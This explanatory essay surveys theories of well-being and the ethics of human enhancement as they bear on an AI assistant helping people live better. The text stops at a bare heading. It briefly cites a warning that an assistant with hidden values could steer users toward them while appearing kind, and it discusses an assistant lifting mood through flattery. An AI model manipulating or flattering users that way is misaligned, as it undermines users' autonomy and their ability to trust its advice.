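# What an AI should treat as human improvement when asked to help people flourish

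## What the request asks and what can count as improvement

People have long asked friends, doctors, clergy and teachers how to live better, and many now ask an AI assistant, a general-purpose AI model that talks with people and acts for them. Philosophers study this question in two fields. The theory of well-being concerns what is good for a person, as opposed to what is useful to others or morally right. The ethics of human enhancement concerns whether people should use drugs, surgery, genetics and other technology to go beyond normal health and ability. Flourishing is a broader term for a life going well as a whole, including health, relationships, character, meaning and happiness. Anyone who builds an assistant to help people live better adopts some view of what "better" means, either openly or by accident.

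Suppose a man of fifty lost his brother two years ago. He is healthy and sleeps and works as usual, but he tells an assistant that he keeps going back over the last weeks in the hospital and would like to live better than this. The assistant could suggest things that lift his mood in the evenings. It could find out what he most wants and help him get it, even if that is never to think about the hospital again. It could encourage him to ring his sister, whom he has not spoken to since the funeral. Or it could help him write about those weeks until he understands them. All of these replies are sensible, but they can conflict, since calling his sister may well make his evening worse. Preferring one reply to another requires a measure of "better". Simply doing what he asks requires one too, because it treats getting what he wants as the measure.

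### Pleasure, desire, objective goods and excellence

The four replies roughly match four families of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the usual division into three (pleasure, desire and objective goods) and treats the excellence of human capacities as one explanation of why objective goods are good. This report treats that explanation as a fourth family because so much of the argument about enhancement concerns capacities.

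Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration, which has the merit of putting all pleasures on one scale. But it also implies, oddly, that an oyster could have a better life than a human. If the oyster's faint, steady pleasure were a thousandth as intense as the average over a rich eighty-year human life, the oyster would only have to live for more than eighty thousand years. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by adding quality to Bentham's measure, so that no amount of oyster pleasure could equal the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. Critics reply that if something other than pleasantness makes one pleasure better than another, then pleasantness is not all that matters.

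Robert Nozick's experience machine is a harder case. The machine gives its user whatever experiences the user would most value, such as writing a great novel, and the user never learns that none of it is real. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake. A milder version for the grieving man would be an assistant that plays his brother so well that the evenings become pleasant again. Many people feel that something has gone wrong there, even if he enjoys every minute. Hedonists answer that believing in goods other than pleasure may itself be useful, because people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at this one example, and that seems right. Still, the example shows that a higher mood score doesn't settle whether a life has improved.

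Desire theorists object to the experience machine because a user who wanted to write a novel has not written one. Economists adopted desire theories because pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to compare, whereas economists can observe people's choices and use them to rank preferences and put a price on them.

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit a person apart from any pleasure or satisfied desire. They follow Aristotle, who thought that people desire things because they believe them good, and they deny that wanting a thing is what makes it good. Perfectionists add that these things are good because they perfect human nature. If understanding one's own life is part of using human reason well, then the man who writes until he understands his loss has gained something, even if he feels no better.

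The usual objection to both views is that they are élitist, because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys it nor wants it. One response is a hybrid theory, on which friendship, for example, benefits people only when they also enjoy it or want it. Another is to accept the charge and reply that an élitist theory can still be true. In either case, a theory of well-being does not by itself justify acting on it. Someone can believe that solitude is bad for people and also that nobody may interfere with a hermit. People who design assistants need to separate the question of what is good for people from the question of what an assistant may do about it, because paternalism (interfering with or steering someone's choices for their own good without their authority) needs a justification beyond a list of goods.

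### The gap between what people prefer and what is good for them

Most software follows some version of the desire theory, because requests and clicks are the evidence it has. So objections to that theory matter here, and philosophers have revised it several times to answer them.

On the simplest desire theory, people are better off to the extent that their present desires are satisfied. This gives the wrong result for a boy who holds a gun to his own head and, for the moment, wants to pull the trigger to get back at his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub. He would be better off putting the gun down. Counting desires over a whole life is the natural way to fix this, but Derek Parfit's addiction case raises a problem for that version too. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure, costs nothing and never runs out. Every morning it creates a strong desire for itself, which the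 user then satisfies. If we simply add up satisfied desires, we have to conclude that the addict's life is going very well.

A desire theorist can answer Parfit by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, since most people want a life without addiction. But this answer has trouble with an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age. Offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he prefers to stay, but he has no conception of what he is turning down. The theorist can then say that the best life is the one a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. John Rawls's grass-counter tests this version too. She is a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her, while others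 think the case proves that what a person wants when fully informed can differ from what is good for them.

These cases do not matter equally to an assistant. The grass-counter is rare, and there is little reason to trust a machine's intuition over hers. The monk's problem is common. People constantly choose among careers, cities and treatments that they cannot picture, and an assistant can help them do so without overruling them. That is much of the appeal of endorsement on reflection, the approval a person would give after thinking clearly with the relevant facts. Parfit's addict is the worrying case, because a product can create the desire it then satisfies and have excellent usage figures as a result.

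Training can also create a gap between what people prefer and what is good for them. Developers commonly have people rank a model's answers, then train the model to produce more answers like the ones ranked highly. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Positive Alignment* that this method does not favour any particular set of values, and that the preferences it captures need not match fuller ideas of flourishing. The problem seems worse than a mismatch of values, because a person picking the better of two replies is expressing a present desire about a piece of text rather than an informed desire about a life.

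### VanderWeele's domains

Researchers need to measure flourishing even though philosophers disagree about what it is. In *On the promotion of human flourishing*, VanderWeele (2017) offers a working list of five domains: happiness (including life satisfaction), physical and mental health, a sense of meaning or purpose, good character, and close relationships. He includes these because, he argues, people generally regard each as an end in itself and nearly everyone wants it. He adds financial and material stability as a sixth domain because, although it is not an end in itself, a life that is going well is unlikely to stay that way without it.

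VanderWeele argues that life satisfaction alone is not an adequate measure of flourishing, because a person could be satisfied while being utterly depraved, friendless, or wholly dependent on narcotics, and few would call that person flourishing. He does see an advantage in a single question about life satisfaction, which lets people weigh the parts of their lives as they see fit. He does not claim that the five domains are complete, and a religious person would almost certainly add communion with God. Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, which VanderWeele directs, has since widened its definition to include the contexts in which a person lives.

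People who hold different theories can all accept the list because it doesn't assume that any one theory is correct. A hedonist can value friendship as a source of pleasure, and a perfectionist can value it as part of a fully human life. This neutrality becomes a problem when domains conflict. VanderWeele's questionnaire has two questions per domain, each scored from 0 to 10, and he proposes adding the scores. A three-point loss in character would then cancel out a three-point gain in happiness. He concedes that the sum is not entirely adequate, but offers it because there is no clear way to weight one domain against another.

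In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) turned VanderWeele's domains into a test for AI models, with 1,229 questions and other language models judging the free-text answers. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, so one low score lowers the result more than it would with an ordinary average. Six scores of 80 and one of 10 have an ordinary average of 70 but a geometric mean of about 59. They also added a seventh dimension, faith and spirituality, although VanderWeele had treated religious community as a pathway to flourishing, like family, work and education, and not as a component of it. The best of the 28 models they tested, all now old, scored 72 out of 100, and faith was among the areas where models fell short. The same answers would get a different score without the seventh dimension or with an ordinary average.

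### Three definitions of enhancement

Bioethicists approached the question of improvement through medicine, where they wanted to know where a doctor's job ends. The November 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the standard definition of enhancements as biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health. Whether an intervention counts as enhancement depends on its use rather than the technology, so ankle surgery is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage.

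This definition needs an account of health. In the best-known one, the philosopher Christopher Boorse describes pathology as a statistically subnormal ability of some part of the body to perform its biological function, relative to species, sex and age (*Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*). To find out whether a seventy-year-old man has a diseased heart, one compares how well it pumps with how well the hearts of other men his age pump. *Normal Functioning and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* (Daniels 2000) draws the resulting distinction between interventions that prevent, cure or ease what people regard as diseases and disabilities and interventions that improve a condition people regard as normal for the species.

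A second definition does not depend on health. *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* (Earp, Sandberg and colleagues, 2014) calls it the functional-augmentative approach. Under this approach, an intervention is an enhancement if it makes some capacity, such as memory or alertness, better at what it normally does. A stimulant that sharpens attention is then an enhancement for both a patient with an attention disorder and a healthy student before an exam.

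Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane proposed the third definition, the welfarist one, in 2011. On their view, a change in a person's biology or psychology is an enhancement if it increases the chance of leading a good life in that person's circumstances. This means comparing the expected goodness of the life with and without the change. The change can be an enhancement whether or not the person was ill, whether it raises or lowers a capacity, and whatever the means, so a conversation could qualify as well as a pill. Because the effect depends on circumstances, duller hearing might be an enhancement for someone who has to live with constant noise, and cosmetic surgery might enhance one person's life and not another's.

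Hirsch (2025) argues that the welfarist account fails as a definition. Calling something an enhancement already implies that it is good for the person, so people cannot use the word neutrally while they argue over an intervention's merits. The account also does not say what well-being is, so it cannot be used to sort cases until somebody supplies a theory. Its defenders left the theory open on purpose, and they say that an enhancement can still be bad overall, for instance when it leads to great injustice. Still, Hirsch seems right that defining an enhancement and judging its benefit are separate tasks. The welfarist account rightly directs attention to whether a change will make the person's life go better, but someone who asks an assistant for help already has that question and needs an answer. For sorting requests, it works better to define an enhancement as an intervention meant to raise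 a capacity or mood above what the person's health requires. This definition leaves open whether the intervention benefits the person.

### Dulling a painful memory

Earp and colleagues discuss a case that distinguishes these views. Some researchers have considered giving soldiers propranolol, a heart drug, to reduce the emotional intensity of their memories of war. Suppose a soldier comes home without a psychiatric diagnosis, remembers one firefight with dread every day, and asks for the drug. Suppose also that the drug works, and the soldier still remembers what happened but with less dread.

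| Theory or definition | Answer for this soldier | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Better off | The drug also flattens good feelings |
| Satisfied desire | Better off, since he wants it | He would not want it if he knew more |
| Objective goods | Uncertain | Whether he loses understanding, or gains friendships |
| Excellence of capacities | Worse off in one respect | The dread was itself impairing his judgement |
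| VanderWeele's domains | Up on happiness and health, uncertain on character and meaning | How one weighs the domains |
| Beyond treatment | An enhancement | A diagnosis, which makes it treatment |
| Increase in a capacity | Not an enhancement | Naming a different capacity |
| Welfarist | An enhancement if his life is likely to go better | The theory of well-being one plugs in |

The case leaves out why the soldier dreads the memory, and theories of well-being differ most over this detail. If he dreads it because he nearly died, it is hard to see what he loses along with the dread. If he dreads it because he shot a civilian, the pain may be part of understanding what he did. Other things being equal, a hedonist has no reason to treat the two soldiers differently, but a perfectionist does, and so does anyone who lists character among the things that make a life go well.

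The capacity view is the weakest of these definitions of enhancement. On that view, the drug cannot be an enhancement because it weakens a capacity, even if it greatly improves the soldier's life. This is Earp and colleagues' main objection, and they give other examples where weakening a capacity could help, such as a counsellor so empathetic that she burns out or a battered spouse who cannot stop loving her abuser. Whether the drug counts as an enhancement on the capacity view also depends on how it is described. It diminishes the soldier if it is described as blunting emotional memory, but enhances him if it is described as improving his concentration by day. Earp and colleagues try to fix the level of description by looking at the higher-order capacity that the intervention targets. That helps with stimulants, which block a chemical process in order to sharpen attention. It helps less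 when one drug affects two higher-order capacities in opposite directions.

The line between treatment and enhancement produces the strangest result. If a doctor diagnoses the soldier with post-traumatic stress disorder, the same pill changes from enhancement to treatment, even though it helps him exactly as much as before.

### Short boys, old women and sad men

The treatment line also runs into trouble with growth hormone, the classic test case. The New Atlantis' *Human Growth Hormone and the Measure of Man* describes two equally short boys, Nate and Carl, only one of whom lacks the hormone. Both will face the same teasing, and neither is responsible for his height. On the normal-function account, injections are treatment for the boy who lacks the hormone and enhancement for the other. The article quotes Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler, who see something "morally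 arbitrary" in relieving the disadvantages of disease while ignoring those of a poor but normal endowment. Daniels is the line's best-known exponent, so he knew this difficulty well. American regulators have since blurred the line further by approving the hormone for children with "idiopathic short stature", which means short stature with no known cause.

Ageing raises a different problem. If a 75-year-old woman forgets names about as often as other women her age, nothing is wrong with her by an age-relative standard. A drug that restored the memory she had at forty would therefore be an enhancement, though to her it would surely feel like getting something back. The standard also fits poorly with medical practice. *Boundaries of Disease* puts the prevalence of high blood pressure at 50% among adults aged 55 to 64 and nearly 75% among those over 70. Doctors treat it even though a condition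 that three-quarters of a group share is hard to call subnormal for that group.

There may be no definite line between low mood and clinical depression. Hirsch notes that no clear biological marker indicates where clinical depression begins. The man who lost his brother is a borderline case. He works and sleeps, but he is sad more often than he would like. One clinician might diagnose an illness and another might not. His sister's company would probably help him as much either way.

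The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes attempts to defend the line between treatment and enhancement by redefining treatment. One definition counts whatever the medical profession endorses, but this lets the profession expand the category at will by describing new problems as medical ones. Another counts whatever restores normal function, which makes vaccines look like enhancements because they raise resistance to disease above its usual level. A third counts whatever responds to a diagnosable malady, which includes vaccines but also includes responses to any complaint for which someone can invent a diagnosis.

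The line may still be useful. Azevedo (2016) defends it against the welfarists and argues that one can support human well-being without giving it up. It is best suited to rationing scarce care, where an insurer or a health service has to stop somewhere and a rough boundary may be better than none. But an assistant that helps a man think about his brother is not rationing anything, so this argument, the best one for the line, does not apply. The line still matters to the assistant in two smaller ways. Signs of illness are a reason to mention a doctor, because illnesses can be dangerous and some respond to treatment. And a healthy person who takes a drug accepts its risks without the benefit of treating a disease. These are good reasons for caution, but they do not settle what would make the person's life better.

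### Why one assistant's measure matters so much

Two movements have shaped much of the debate about improving people beyond health. Transhumanists think people should be free, and often encouraged, to use technology to exceed present human limits. Roache and Savulescu (2016) say in *Enhancing Conservatism* that transhumanists typically welcome technologies that promise, for example, to extend life beyond the expected human span or raise intelligence above ordinary levels.

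Bioconservatives hold that people should resist some technological changes to human nature, even safe ones that people want. They fear that enhancement would destroy goods more valuable than the ones it is meant to provide. Their critics suspect them of status quo bias, which is preferring the current state of things because it is current. A thought experiment called the reversal test is meant to detect this bias.

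Few people who ask an assistant for help will have heard of either movement, but the reply they get can lean towards one or the other. If someone complains of tiredness, a list of stimulants leans one way and a talk on accepting one's limits leans the other. A human adviser with a lopsided idea of the good life does limited damage, because other advisers have different biases and clients can compare them. But a bias in a widely used model affects all its conversations in the same direction. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. If one in a thousand of them brings a request like the grieving man's, that is a million conversations a month.

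In the same paper, Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, support building AI that promotes flourishing. They warn, however, that a system with hidden beliefs about the good life could push its users towards a narrow set of values while presenting this as kindness. They propose letting users decide how the system should help them. Some people may want a system that simply follows instructions, while others may authorise one to hold them to their own longer-term goals, and in both cases the goals remain the user's. When someone just asks for help and has authorised nothing, the developer's choice of measure determines what counts as improvement, whether that measure appears in the rules that AI companies publish for their models or only in what the training happened to reward.

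## The case for going beyond normal health and ability

Transhumanists argue that the reasons to cure a sick person are usually also reasons to enhance a healthy one. If they are right, an assistant should take a healthy person's wish for a better memory or mood as seriously as a sick person's wish to recover.

### Ordinary values without a cut-off

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the simplest version of the argument in a 2007 essay. He starts from the undisputed claims that it is good to pull a six-year-old off a railway track and to cure a 45-year-old of a debilitating illness. If the reason is that life and health are good, then it is also good to save a 95-year-old from dying of old age, or to restore the vigour of a 120-year-old who is starting to feel unwell. Anyone who disagrees has to say at what age life stops being good, and why. Yudkowsky concludes that transhumanism is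 ordinary humanism without special cases or an upper limit.

Yudkowsky argues the same way about intelligence. Suppose lead in the environment threatens to lower a boy's IQ from 120 to 110, and his sister's IQ is already 110. Everyone would want to protect the boy. If an IQ of 120 is worth protecting in him, Yudkowsky sees no reason not to raise his sister's to 120, given a safe way to do it.

This argument works well against cut-offs that nobody can explain, but it does less to show that there is no upper limit. Many good things have limits with clear reasons behind them. For example, confidence helps a surgeon until it leads her to stop checking her work. Life and health may be unusual in that having more of them rarely makes anything else worse. Moods and abilities are often more like confidence, so the case for increasing each one needs its own argument.

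The philosopher John Harris goes further in *Getting better all the time*, an article about his book *Enhancing Evolution*, and argues that people have a moral duty to enhance. He derives this duty from the duties to do good and not to harm, since withholding a beneficial enhancement leaves others more vulnerable and less able to live healthy, fulfilling lives. One of his examples is research at the California Institute of Technology on engineering cells to resist HIV and cancer. Such resistance goes beyond normal functioning for the species, and it is hard to see why anyone should hope the research fails. According to Rubin (2008), a critical reviewer of the book, Harris also holds that enhancement has the same goal as education, so if one is good the other must be too.

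Another review, *Enhancing Evolution* (2009), quotes a recurring line from the book: "If it wasn't good for you, it wouldn't be enhancement". Like the welfarist definition, this makes enhancement good by definition, so it does not help to decide which interventions qualify. A duty to enhance gives an adviser very little guidance until there is evidence that a particular drug or habit does people good.

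### Bostrom's posthumans

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far above what any current human could reach without new technology. He considers three capacities: healthspan (how long someone stays fully healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion. He claims that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people alive now. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, and he sets aside whether the change is feasible, what it would cost and how it would affect society.

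Bostrom's main evidence is that people already want more of these capacities. In one survey, 64% of respondents said that living to 100 or beyond would be worth it even if they had to exercise, watch their diet and avoid smoking, alcohol and stress, though only 27% said they would like to live that long. Another study asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 whether they would accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health. About 41% would not give up any time, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. Bostrom also suspects that gifted musicians are at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music. If so, extra ability, unlike extra money, does not matter less to people the more they have.

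The evidence about longer life is fairly good, because very old people know what another year is like. The evidence about cognition is mostly Bostrom's own impression, and he concedes that some talented people may have become talented because they wanted to be so much. Emotion is the hardest of the three to judge. Bostrom thinks most people could enjoy life far more than they do. But he also counts responding to events with appropriate feeling as part of emotional capacity, and his imagined posthuman still gets angry when anger is justified. So feeling happier is not always an emotional improvement, even on his view.

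Some critics fear that enhancement would degrade posthumans. Leon Kass wants people to respect their nature as a gift. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replies that some of nature's gifts are harmful, such as cancer, dementia and the human tendency to cruelty. He also objects to using Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a warning against enhancement, because the rulers in that novel deliberately stunt most people's minds. If dignity means a basic right to respect, he sees no reason why giving it to posthumans would take it from anyone else, just as women gained full moral status without men losing theirs. If dignity means excellence of character, posthumans might have more of it than people do now. These arguments seem enough to show that enhancement need not degrade anyone, though a society might still drift into empty contentment without any ruler planning it.

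### Can anyone want a life they cannot imagine?

Another objection is that becoming posthuman is not an intelligible goal. If posthumans would have thoughts and feelings that no human brain can produce, people who want to become posthuman do not know what they want. A deeper version of the objection holds that "better" and "worse" make sense only within a human way of life, with its relationships, roles and projects. By analogy, a thriving clover is doing just as well as a thriving rhododendron, and it would be odd to say that the clover would be better off as one.

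Bostrom answers that plants have interests only in the loose sense that a clock "needs" winding, whereas people care about things and can come to care about new ones. A farmer has reason to look after her crops while she is a farmer, but that gives her no reason to remain one. He answers the simpler version of the objection by pointing out that children cannot understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, yet nobody thinks growing up is bad for them. He also imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley, until a man climbs the ridge and returns to describe plains, lakes and a sea. Bostrom thinks the villagers could reasonably expect to find something valuable beyond the valley, and he thinks the range of possible posthuman lives is similarly vast.

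The reply about the clover is convincing, but the other two are weaker. A child can learn about love from adults who have experienced it, but nobody can report back from a posthuman life. And a vast country probably contains bad places as well as good ones, so there is good reason to send a few explorers but not yet to move everyone there. The objection is weaker for smaller changes, though. A woman who wants to remember names as well as her sister does knows what she is asking for, and an assistant will get many more requests like hers than requests to become posthuman.

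A person might also change so much that someone else, in effect, gets the benefit. Bostrom agrees that an ordinary man would gain nothing by turning into Joseph Haydn if he lost all his memories and aims. But he thinks that gradual, freely chosen change that leaves memories, relationships and most basic desires in place is more like growing up. Even then, it could be bad for some people, such as a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who does not want him to change.

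### Greater capacity and a better life

Even a gain in ability that we can understand may not make anyone's life better. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) quotes the ethicist Søren Holm, who sees no general connection between intelligence and happiness, or between intelligence and getting what one wants. Holm adds that much of the benefit of being tall or clever comes from being taller or cleverer than other people, so it disappears once everyone has the same advantage.

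Bostrom and Ord find this puzzling, because people do not usually talk that way about education. When a whole town learns to read, everyone can read the label on a medicine bottle, even though no one gains an edge over the neighbours. Greater intelligence could also help people cure diseases and solve other shared problems. In his 2008 paper, Bostrom adds that capacities are good in the way money is, since money normally helps its owner even though it occasionally leads to the owner being robbed.

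This reply works better for societies than for individuals. A country can gain a great deal from cleverer scientists even if the scientists are no happier, but an assistant usually advises individuals. What is true on average can also be false for one person, as with the counsellor whose unusual empathy burns her out. So someone who asks for a sharper mind has probably asked for something good, but it is worth finding out what they want it for.

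### The reversal test

Critics of enhancement who are accused of status quo bias can reply that supporters of enhancement like new things because they are new. Bostrom and Ord offer a way to test whether the critics are biased. Psychologists have found status quo bias in many settings. In one study, researchers asked two groups of electricity customers in California, one with reliable service and one with unreliable service, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the group with reliable service chose what they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58% chose what they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's service.

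The reversal test has four steps:

1. Take a proposal to change some quantity, such as average intelligence, that a critic thinks would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask the critic whether changing it in the opposite direction would be good.
3. If the critic thinks that would be bad too, point out what this implies: the present level is better than the levels on either side of it.
4. Ask why. If the critic has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

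The critic is claiming that today's level of the quantity is a local optimum, meaning that a small increase or decrease would have worse consequences. A quantity that can vary over a wide range usually has only a few local optima, so it would be a coincidence if today's level were one of them. Bostrom and Ord apply this argument to an American presidential council that worried about much longer lives but did not want shorter ones. They say the council owed its readers a reason for thinking that the present maximum lifespan is about right.

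Critics can pass the test if they want a change in the opposite direction, as Michael Sandel seems to when he objects to the control parents already have over their children. They can also pass it by explaining why the present level is good, or at least why people should keep it. Bostrom and Ord discuss four such explanations and argue that none of them justifies opposing greater intelligence.

Natural selection may already have brought a trait to its best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. This is less likely for intelligence, because people now have to read and calculate, which their distant ancestors did not.

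**Transition costs.** The United States may be right to keep miles and pounds even if metric units are better, because switching is expensive. Making everyone four inches taller would require new doors, cars and clothes for no obvious benefit, so Bostrom and Ord favor leaving height as it is. Greater intelligence would also require adjustments, in schools for example, but people would make them once and keep the benefits permanently.

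The possible losses from enhancement may be larger than the possible gains, but uncertainty alone does not show this, because surprises can also be good. If early hominids had debated whether to become as clever as modern humans, they could hardly have foreseen poetry. Cleverer people might also be better at preventing disasters such as pandemics.

Some philosophers hold the person-affecting view that people should benefit those who exist, or who will exist anyway, and have no duty to create new people with better lives. That view matters for decisions about future children, but it isn't an objection to modestly improving people who are already alive. Nobody would eat lead paint to become slightly less intelligent, so it is odd to think that becoming slightly more intelligent would be bad.

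These answers are persuasive for small changes. Bostrom and Ord admit that the test is less decisive for large ones, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a peak. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord miss another way critics can meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

### Poisoned water

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to deal with all four explanations at once. Suppose a chemical gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. It will cause mild brain damage that makes everyone slightly less intelligent. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the loss. Most people would say everyone should take it.

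Years later the chemical begins to disappear. People's brains slowly recover, and because the therapy is permanent, they will end up more intelligent than before the poisoning. It would be absurd to put fresh poison in the water to keep intelligence from rising. Letting people recover leads to the same result as giving them the therapy when there was never any poison. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the result is good in one case, it should be good in the other.

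A critic who opposes adding fresh poison has already accounted for the transition costs and risks of a cleverer population, because these arise whether people become cleverer through recovery or enhancement. That makes this version of the test harder to answer. But poisoning people is wrong for reasons other than its effect on average intelligence, and letting people recover is different from altering them. Bostrom and Ord accept that such differences may matter morally, and say that they are comparing only consequences. People in the story also have years of experience with the therapy, which people considering a real enhancement would not have.

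### Why evolution may have left room for improvement

The idea that nature knows best deserves a closer look because it underlies much of the ordinary unease about enhancement. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) find some truth in it. The body is extremely complicated, and doctors often do harm even when they are only trying to repair it. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore suggest that anyone proposing an enhancement should first explain why people have not already evolved that way. They describe three kinds of good explanation.

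Some of the trade-offs that shaped human evolution have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce. Many people would now happily take a drug that gave them more mental energy if its only drawback was that they burned more calories. Bostrom and Sandberg are more wary of caffeine and modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists do not fully understand its other functions.

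Another answer is that evolution could not have produced the improvement, because natural selection works through small steps, each of which has to be an advantage. A smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection may be unable to eliminate the organ gradually, even though a surgeon can remove it in one operation.

The last answer is that people value things that natural selection does not favour. Contraception is one example, and Bostrom and Sandberg think happiness is another. People quickly get used to good fortune and want more. Jealousy, anxiety and envy may have made our ancestors miserable while helping them to leave descendants. This reasoning would explain why people did not evolve a higher baseline of happiness, and it gives no reason to think they would be worse off with one.

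Anyone who gives this last answer still has to say what disadvantage the change would have had for our ancestors, and whether it matters today. If nobody can think of one, there may be a hidden side effect. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, mention mice engineered to have better memories that also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. They stress that a good answer removes only one reason for pessimism and does not replace clinical trials. They also reply to the objection that they overestimate how well evolution works, saying that this mistake would make people too cautious about enhancement rather than too bold.

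That may be so, but a mistaken story about the past can still make people too bold, and such stories are easy to invent. Anxiety may be a burden left over from a more dangerous world, but it also prompts people to see a doctor about a lump. So it would be a mistake to treat a plan to reduce anxiety as simply a plan to increase happiness.

### A slightly more cheerful user

Bostrom and Ord say their tests also apply to proposals to improve emotional well-being. Suppose a developer proposes to train an assistant so that conversations leave users slightly more cheerful than they do now, and a colleague objects that this would be bad for people. The colleague would almost certainly also object to leaving users slightly less cheerful. Together, the two objections imply that the assistant's present effect on mood is just right, although it may well be an accident of how the developer trained it.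 The colleague should therefore explain why a change in either direction would be worse.

Three of Bostrom and Ord's four explanations give little reason for caution here, because the assistant's tone did not evolve, changing it is fairly easy, and a slightly more cheerful user is still the same person. Risk is a better reason, because a change in a popular assistant affects a huge number of people at once, and low spirits sometimes help people realize that they are in the wrong job.

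The colleague's best answer is that a good mood is one that fits the facts. Adjusting an accurate thermometer in either direction makes it worse, so leaving it alone isn't a sign of bias. Similarly, a man who has just lost his brother has reason to be sad, and an assistant might not help him by making him feel slightly better or slightly worse than the loss warrants. This explains how raising and lowering someone's mood could both be bad, but only for people whose mood already fits their circumstances. Many people are gloomier than their circumstances warrant, and for them the developer still has the better argument.

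The colleague may also object to how the assistant would improve people's mood, not to the improvement itself. If the assistant would cheer people up by flattering them, the test should be applied to flattery, and many people would be glad to have less of it. The double reversal test shows the same difference. Suppose a dark winter is about to lower everyone's spirits, and the assistant makes up for it by encouraging people to see their friends. When spring comes, nobody would want them to stop seeing their friends just to return to their old level of cheerfulness. If the assistant had kept their spirits up with compliments instead, they might be happy for the compliments to stop.

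So the test gives the developer some reason to favour a small lift in mood, at least when the lift comes from something worth having anyway and the user is not sad for good reason. The developer would still need a trial to find out whether the new assistant makes anyone more cheerful, and for how long.

It also does not follow that the assistant should urge people to become more cheerful. Bostrom and Ord ask only which outcome would be better, and they leave open whether there are moral limits on how to bring it about. A man may be free to have a hair transplant, and it might make him happier, but a barber who suggests it at every haircut is overstepping. Bostrom defends enhancement largely as a matter of individual choice. He thinks nobody should impose one answer on everyone, and that those who want others to choose wisely should rely on information, public debate and education.

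Harris comes closer to giving others a reason to press enhancement on people, since he believes in a duty to enhance. But his article is mostly about what parents and societies may do for children, who cannot yet decide for themselves as an adult talking to an assistant can. If the grieving man asks how to feel less low in the evenings, the transhumanists give the assistant good reasons to help him without waiting for a diagnosis. But if he has said only that he would like to live better, their arguments don't justify assuming that he wants to feel less low.

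## The case for restraint

Bioconservatives have several independent arguments against enhancement. Someone who sees nothing sacred in nature may still doubt that happiness from a pill is worth much, and someone who would gladly take the pill may worry about how enhancement would affect equal rights. None of the arguments below depends on the technology being dangerous, so better safety testing would not answer them.

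### Giftedness and the drive to mastery

In *The Case Against Perfection*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) warns against "hyperagency", the ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to serve human purposes (quoted in Christianity Today's *Content & Context*, 2004). He thinks this is a bigger problem than the one many critics raise, that enhancement makes effort unnecessary. In his view, the drive to mastery makes people forget the "giftedness" of life, meaning that nobody's talents are wholly their own doing, however hard they have worked to develop them.

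Sandel expects humility and solidarity to weaken and responsibility to grow. Parents learn humility by loving a child whose traits they did not choose. If they could choose those traits, they would be answerable for the result. People who see their talents as luck also have a reason to share the rewards with the unlucky. Solidarity would weaken if they came to believe they had earned everything, because they might then feel that they owe nothing.

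Prenatal testing has already increased what parents can be blamed for. Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) points out that in most rich countries where abortion is legal, having a child with Down syndrome is usually a choice, even if the parents only chose not to have the test. It also usefully corrects Sandel, arguing that people will more likely come to see other people's talents, or lack of them, as somebody's responsibility, whatever they think about their own.

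The philosopher Frances Kamm replied to Sandel in *Is There a Problem with Enhancement?* (2005). She argues that most people who want a better memory want to remember things, and don't seek mastery for its own sake. A bad motive reflects on a person's character but need not make the act wrong. A surgeon who operates because she enjoys power over life and death still does right by her patients. Sandel also accepts medicine, which overrides nature too. People look for certain qualities in a partner and then love the particular person they find, so parents can hope for certain traits in a future child and still love whichever child arrives. Allen Buchanan adds in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that wanting to improve something is different from wanting to control everything, and that enhanced people would still have plenty in their lives they could not control.

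These replies seem right about any single enhancement. Sandel may still be right that solidarity would weaken across a whole society, though a country could keep insuring everyone regardless of what they or their parents chose. Kamm's own worry may matter more than giftedness. She thinks people have a limited idea of the good things a person can be, so if they designed their children, they would pick a few familiar traits and miss others they hadn't thought of.

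### Effort

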